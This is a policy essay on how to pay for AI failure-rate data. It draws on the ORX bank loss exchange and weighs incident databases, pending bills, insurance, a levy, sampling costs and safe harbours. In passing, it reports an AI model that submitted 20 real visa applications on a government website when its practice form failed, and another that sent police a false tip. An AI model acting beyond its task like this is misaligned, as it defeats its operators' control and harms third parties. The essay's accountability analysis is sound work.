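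Twelve banks had founded ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, in 2002, while regulators were still drafting the rules. Members submit every operational loss of €20,000 or more, using common definitions, and receive anonymised records of other members' losses. No regulator ordered them to join ORX. But suppose an approved model let a bank hold €500 million less capital, and each euro of capital cost it 8 cents a year more than other funding. Approval would save the bank €40 million a year, probably far more than it would spend on supplying and buying loss data.

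ORX produces rough loss rates. Its members also report their income by type of business, so analysts can calculate losses per billion euros of income. Income is a poor substitute for the number of payments or trades, though, because a bank that doubles its fees and changes nothing else will halve its loss rate. ORX shares the detailed data only with members and gives outsiders yearly summaries.

In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to abolish the models, because they were complex and different banks' results were hard to compare. The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income, with an adjustment for its own past losses that national regulators can switch off. The European Union has applied the formula without the adjustment since January 2025. A bank that uses the formula no longer needs data on its rivals' losses to calculate this minimum.

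ORX survived and still has more than 100 members. It publishes yearly loss reports and has added other services, including news about large losses and work with insurers. Banks still have to plan for severe losses and explain their plans to supervisors, and they can learn from a fraud at another bank before they suffer a similar one.

This does not show that banks would have built ORX without the capital rules. By 2017 its members had agreed on definitions, set up reporting systems and collected 15 years of loss data, so each could keep access to a large and useful database for the price of another year's membership. The founders had to pay in 2002, before there was much data to share, but they could expect regulators to make the data valuable.

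## Which arrangements could pay for AI failure rates?

Most current proposals would pay for more reports of AI failures, but not for a count of how much people use AI. The table compares five of these proposals, followed by two illustrative designs, a levy and a sampling programme.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Why report truthfully | Use measured? | Who may use the data | Stays current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
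| Voluntary NIST database | Taxpayers | Confidentiality and legal protection | No | Contributors, with less detail for the public | Quick warnings, but no rates |
| Compulsory severe-incident reports | Developers, plus taxpayers for staff | Fines | No | Mainly regulators | Quick, but few events per model |
| Insurers' pool | Insurers and their clients | Clients must report losses to be paid | Only if developers share usage | Members | Slow if it waits for claims to close |
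| Public EU registry | Probably taxpayers | A legal duty, if it draws on compulsory reports | Not by itself | Everyone | Depends on reporting deadlines |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Developers or deployers | Same as the pool | Policy-years, and use if premiums depend on it | The insurer, unless the law says otherwise | Updated at each renewal |
| Levy (illustrative) | Developers | Auditors can check bills | Yes | Everyone, as totals | Yes, if split by model version |
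| Sampling (illustrative) | Taxpayers or a levy | Outsiders choose the sample | Yes | Everyone, as rates | Updated every quarter |

### A voluntary database at NIST

Several American groups want NIST to run a confidential database like the one NASA runs for pilots. Companies would report failures and near misses in return for a safe harbour, which legally protects the report or whoever makes it from certain penalties or uses in court. NIST sets standards but does not punish companies, so they may trust it more than they would a regulator.

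Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, estimate that such a database would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They based this estimate on the budgets of other government programmes, not on a costed plan. They also suggest giving earlier or fuller access to the data to contributors who share redacted versions of their own reports. That would make the detailed records a club good and give companies a reason to contribute.

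Supporters of a national database include the Future Society (an AI governance nonprofit), the Center for Data Innovation and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Robusto also argues for one in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends accepting reports from individual employees as well as companies.

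CSIS also supports the idea and describes a "remarkable consensus" behind it, but the groups it lists agree on less than that suggests. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory collection, while Illinois sends its reports to a state agency. Some supporters are also connected. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and employs one of the 37 co-authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which CSIS cites as part of the consensus. Fathom also developed the idea of licensing "independent verification organisations" to check AI systems, which is another of the CSIS paper's four recommendations. The sponsorship, which CSIS discloses, doesn't make its argument wrong.

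Part of the voluntary system already exists. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The practices include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

The practices cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. For example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Developers who follow the practices keep secure logs, which they could also use to count how often their agents ran.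 But the practices don't cover ordinary failures after release, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice.

### Could actuaries calculate base rates from it?

CSIS argues that once reports accumulate by sector and type of use, "actuaries can begin estimating base rates". But the aviation system it wants to copy produces warnings and lessons, not rates.

Estimating AI failure rates from incident reports requires knowing how often the tools were used and what share of their errors were reported. Suppose NIST received 300 reports of AI tools choosing the wrong medical billing code and 60 of AI tools approving fraudulent invoices. If the tools had chosen 600 million codes and checked 6 million invoices, there would be 0.5 reports per million codes and 10 per million invoices, a rate 20 times higher for invoices. But if hospitals reported one error in 1,000 and finance departments one in 10, the true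 error rates would be 500 per million codes and 100 per million invoices, five times higher for billing.

An actuary would therefore need both the amount of use and the share of failures that companies report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists what an incident database should record, including the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the cause, but the list has no entry for use. To produce rates, the database would need:

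- monthly totals of uses from every participating company, split by model version and type of task
- a return from companies that found no failures, to distinguish them from companies that didn't look or didn't take part
- checks on a random sample of ordinary uses, to estimate how many failures nobody reports
- for insurance prices, the share of failures that lead to claims and what those claims cost

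A trusted host could give each company a code number and file its failures and usage totals under that number. If the reports were fully anonymous, NIST could not match them to the usage of the companies that sent them.

### Compulsory reports and the bills in Congress

Companies are least likely to volunteer their worst failures. CSIS therefore wants a law requiring reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, alongside the voluntary database. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society proposes a similar split, with compulsory reports of deaths, infrastructure disruptions and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not produce useful information. He prefers to focus narrowly on critical incidents.

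A duty to report only severe incidents costs less than a broader one, but those incidents are too rare to give a general failure rate. Legislators could cheaply get a rate for severe harms by also requiring developers to file usage totals every quarter, whether or not anything went wrong.

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would have 180 days to set up a confidential reporting channel, according to PolicyRisk (2026). An earlier draft would have given NIST's AI centre $100 million a year and had it license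 the auditors.

The bill is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Another House bill, from June, would require developers to report dangerous things a model could do, rather than failures that happened (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

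AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, supports the FRONTIER Act, and its policy director praised the bill's auditing provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, works at AVERI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill because it would override some state laws and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

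The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hoefer reports that its AI task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

### A public registry for the EU

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a public EU registry of AI incidents and describes it as infrastructure for the insurance market, according to CSIS. EU law already requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, so the registry would mainly make those incidents public. A new insurer or a university could then study the same cases as the largest insurer.

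Publishing the reports could also make them less useful, because a company that expects journalists and claimants to read its report has a reason to write as little as the law allows. The EU could keep the detailed accounts confidential and publish the number of incidents and uses for each type of system. Companies could then explain failures candidly, and outsiders could still calculate a failure rate.

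### A pool run by insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers and reinsurers pool their claims data and combine it with public incident reports. It argues that the best insurers would then earn slimmer margins but sell far more cover. It estimates that cyber insurance pays for only 1% to 10% of the economy's cyber losses, partly because insurers failed to cooperate. But each insurer could still use the others' records without contributing its own.

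Reinsurers may be able to solve this problem. Cyber insurers depend heavily on reinsurers, to whom they pass on about half of their premiums. If AI insurers did the same, a reinsurer could refuse cover to any insurer that didn't record AI claims in a standard form. The report recommends only that reinsurers "encourage" standard recording.

Insurance regulators could also collect the number of AI policies, the premiums and the losses from every insurer, as the report suggests. If insurers had 40,000 such policies in force for a year and received 600 claims, the rate would be 1.5 claims per 100 policy-years. CSIS wants insurers to declare by a deadline whether each type of policy covers or excludes AI, as Lloyd's began requiring for cyber risks in 2019. That would reduce silent coverage and make AI claims easier to identify. A rate per use would still require usage figures from developers or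 clients.

### Compulsory liability insurance

The amount of data from compulsory insurance would depend on who had to buy it. Trout proposes a specialised insurer that would cover only a few major AI developers, and only against catastrophes. Trout would also bar captive insurers owned by a single developer, so no developer could keep its loss records entirely to itself.

Five insured developers would produce only five policy-years of data a year, and perhaps no claims for decades. If 200,000 deployers had to buy cover and 1% of them claimed each year, insurers would receive 2,000 claims a year, more than the 1,082 that actuaries want for full credibility. But Trout thinks a broad, shallow requirement would be worse for safety, because customers and courts already push companies to prevent small product failures. The insurance that Trout expects to prevent the most harm would therefore produce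 little data on everyday failures.

### An illustrative levy

A levy on AI developers could pay for measuring failure rates without relying on volunteers. If the government wanted to raise $20 million a year and developers earned $100 billion a year from business customers, the levy would be 0.02% of that revenue, or $20 on a $100,000 contract. Developers are the easiest companies to charge because there are few large ones and they hold most of the usage logs.

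Charging developers by use instead of revenue would also produce the denominator for failure rates, much as workers' compensation premiums produce payroll data. Developers might understate their usage to pay less, but that would make their products look more dangerous. A developer with 500 failures in 10 million uses has a rate of 5 per 100,000. If it declared only 8 million uses, its published rate would rise to 6.25. The government should not charge for each reported failure, since that would penalize honest reporting.

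The levy would miss companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how much they use it. Charging those companies directly would mean collecting many small payments. The government could instead exempt them from the levy and estimate their use from surveys.

### An illustrative sampling programme

Reviewers could measure common failures by checking a random sample of ordinary uses. Suppose 40 hospitals use AI to draft a million medical notes each quarter. An independent body picks 10,000 notes at random from the full logs, and medical reviewers compare each with a recording of the visit. They count a failure if the doctor signed a note containing an AI error that could change the patient's treatment.

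| Cost (all figures assumed) | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 10,000 notes × 15 minutes × $150 an hour | $375,000 |
| Second review | 1,000 notes × 15 minutes × $150 an hour | $37,500 |
| Sampling, statistics and management | Fixed amount | $87,500 |
| **Total each quarter** | | **$500,000** |
| Secure access to records, first year only | 40 hospitals × $10,000 | $400,000 |

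The programme would cost $2.4 million in its first year and $2 million a year after that. The budget Croxton and colleagues propose for an incident database would pay for four to ten programmes of this size.

If the reviewers found 200 failures, the rate would be 2%. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.27 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 1.7% and 2.3%. If failures clustered in certain hospitals and doubled the variance, the margin would grow to 0.39 points.

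Reviewers' mistakes could affect the measured rate more than chance does. If reviewers missed one failure in five, the true rate would be 2.5%, outside the margin of error. The second review helps estimate how many failures reviewers miss, so it should include notes in which the first reviewer found nothing.

Sampling works badly for rare harms. If one note in 20,000 led to an injury, a sample of 10,000 notes would have a 61% chance of containing no such note. To find the 68 injuries needed for a rough rate, reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million notes, which at $50 each would cost about $68 million. Requiring hospitals to report injuries and dividing the number of reports by the same usage totals would cost much less, though it would still miss injuries that nobody noticed or reported.

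Customer service conversations would cost less to sample. Any answer that contradicts the company's written policy could be counted as a failure, and a reviewer earning $30 an hour might check a conversation in five minutes. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 conversations would cost $25,000 in wages, plus access and management.

A company could refuse to take part, though it couldn't hide its failures by choosing which uses the reviewers saw. If only careful hospitals joined, the published rate would be too low. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring companies to take part if they want to sell AI tools to public hospitals.

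### Safe harbours and victims' evidence

CSIS wants Congress to protect incident reports from discovery in lawsuits and from freedom-of-information requests. Otherwise, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a victim prove what the company knew and when.

Jeanmarie argues that a well-designed reporting system would make a company less likely to lose a lawsuit, because it could show that it learned from reported incidents and improved its product. That seems right for a company that fixes its faults, but one that reported a fault and then ignored it would have created evidence against itself, so it would still want legal protection.

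The dispute depends on how much the safe harbour covers. Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's records, and the developer sends NIST its logs with a frank explanation of the cause. A narrow safe harbour would keep the explanation out of court but let the clinic demand the original logs from the developer. A broad one might protect the logs too, and developers could then hide damaging evidence by attaching it to a report. The narrow version seems better because it encourages frank reports without leaving victims worse off than if nobody had reported. It may attract fewer reports, but random sampling would reveal how many failures went unreported.

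Some proposals would protect companies from liability, not just protect their reports. Under an Ohio bill, if a company's AI system passed a check by a licensed verifier, the company would be presumed not liable for the harms the check covered. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hidden risks. The bill would reward companies for passing a check rather than for publishing a failure rate.

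Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that a public body would license the verifiers and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier could still lose business by being strict. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers to developers.

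A House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI claim damages from developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill would give developers more reason to prevent failures, but it might also discourage them from recording failures.

A safe harbour also needs a reporting deadline, but one that starts at discovery gives companies little reason to look for failures sooner. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police fairly quickly, in early October, but by then they had gone more than two months without knowing the tip was false. Regulators could require companies to report when each failure happened and when they discovered it, and publish the average delay.

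### What to publish and how to define it

Publishing totals without names may not keep companies anonymous. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figures to find its rival's. A host could refuse to publish any figure based on fewer than five companies, but three developers supply the models behind most AI products. Grouping the data by deployer would be safer, since thousands of companies use those models. Lawmakers could instead accept that large developers' failure rates will be public and keep only case details confidential.

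Common definitions make it possible to compare companies, but a definition broad enough for every sector may be too vague to use. Reviewers of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warned that a general reporting system could either miss important details or overburden companies. The paper suggests recording general types of AI failure and leaving the details to each sector's existing systems.

Every sector could record the model version, number of uses and type of error in the same way, but define its own unit of use and harms. A national figure should not average a 2% error rate in medical notes with a 2% error rate in customer service, because a wrong dose and a wrong refund deadline are not equally serious.

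### Would the rates be out of date?

The strongest argument against paying for failure rates is that they may describe models nobody uses any more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that AI failure data will lose its value within months. If the hospitals changed models every six months, and the sampling programme spent three months collecting notes and two months reviewing them, the result would be useful for only one month. The money might do more good testing new models before release.

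The programme could produce a failure rate sooner by drawing its whole sample from a new model's first two weeks, since the hospitals produce about 150,000 notes in that time. If the review took another month, hospitals would have the rate for the remaining four and a half months. Early results could mislead if doctors were still learning to use the new model, so the programme would have to check the rate again later.

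Old rates can also help people interpret tests of new models. Suppose three successive models made errors in 8%, 6% and 4% of test notes, and 4%, 3% and 2% of the notes doctors signed in real use still contained errors. The rate in use was half the test rate each time, so a new model with errors in 3% of test notes would probably have a rate in use of about 1.5%. That estimate could be too low if the new model made subtler mistakes that doctors were less likely to catch. But without the earlier measurements from real use, nobody could estimate the new model's rate from its test score.

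Whether a rate is worth its cost also depends on how many people can use it. Suppose each error in a signed note costs $50 on average, and publishing the rates leads hospitals to choose tools that make a quarter fewer errors. At an error rate of 2%, that saves 25 cents a note, so a programme costing $2 million a year would break even at 8 million notes a year. The 40 hospitals in the example produce 4 million, so the programme would cost more than it saved if only they used the results. If hospitals producing 40 million notes could use them, the programme would save five times its cost.

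The objection is therefore convincing for a single failure rate covering all AI, and for tools that few people use or that change every few weeks. It is much weaker for widely used tools that do the same job year after year, because one sample can help thousands of buyers.
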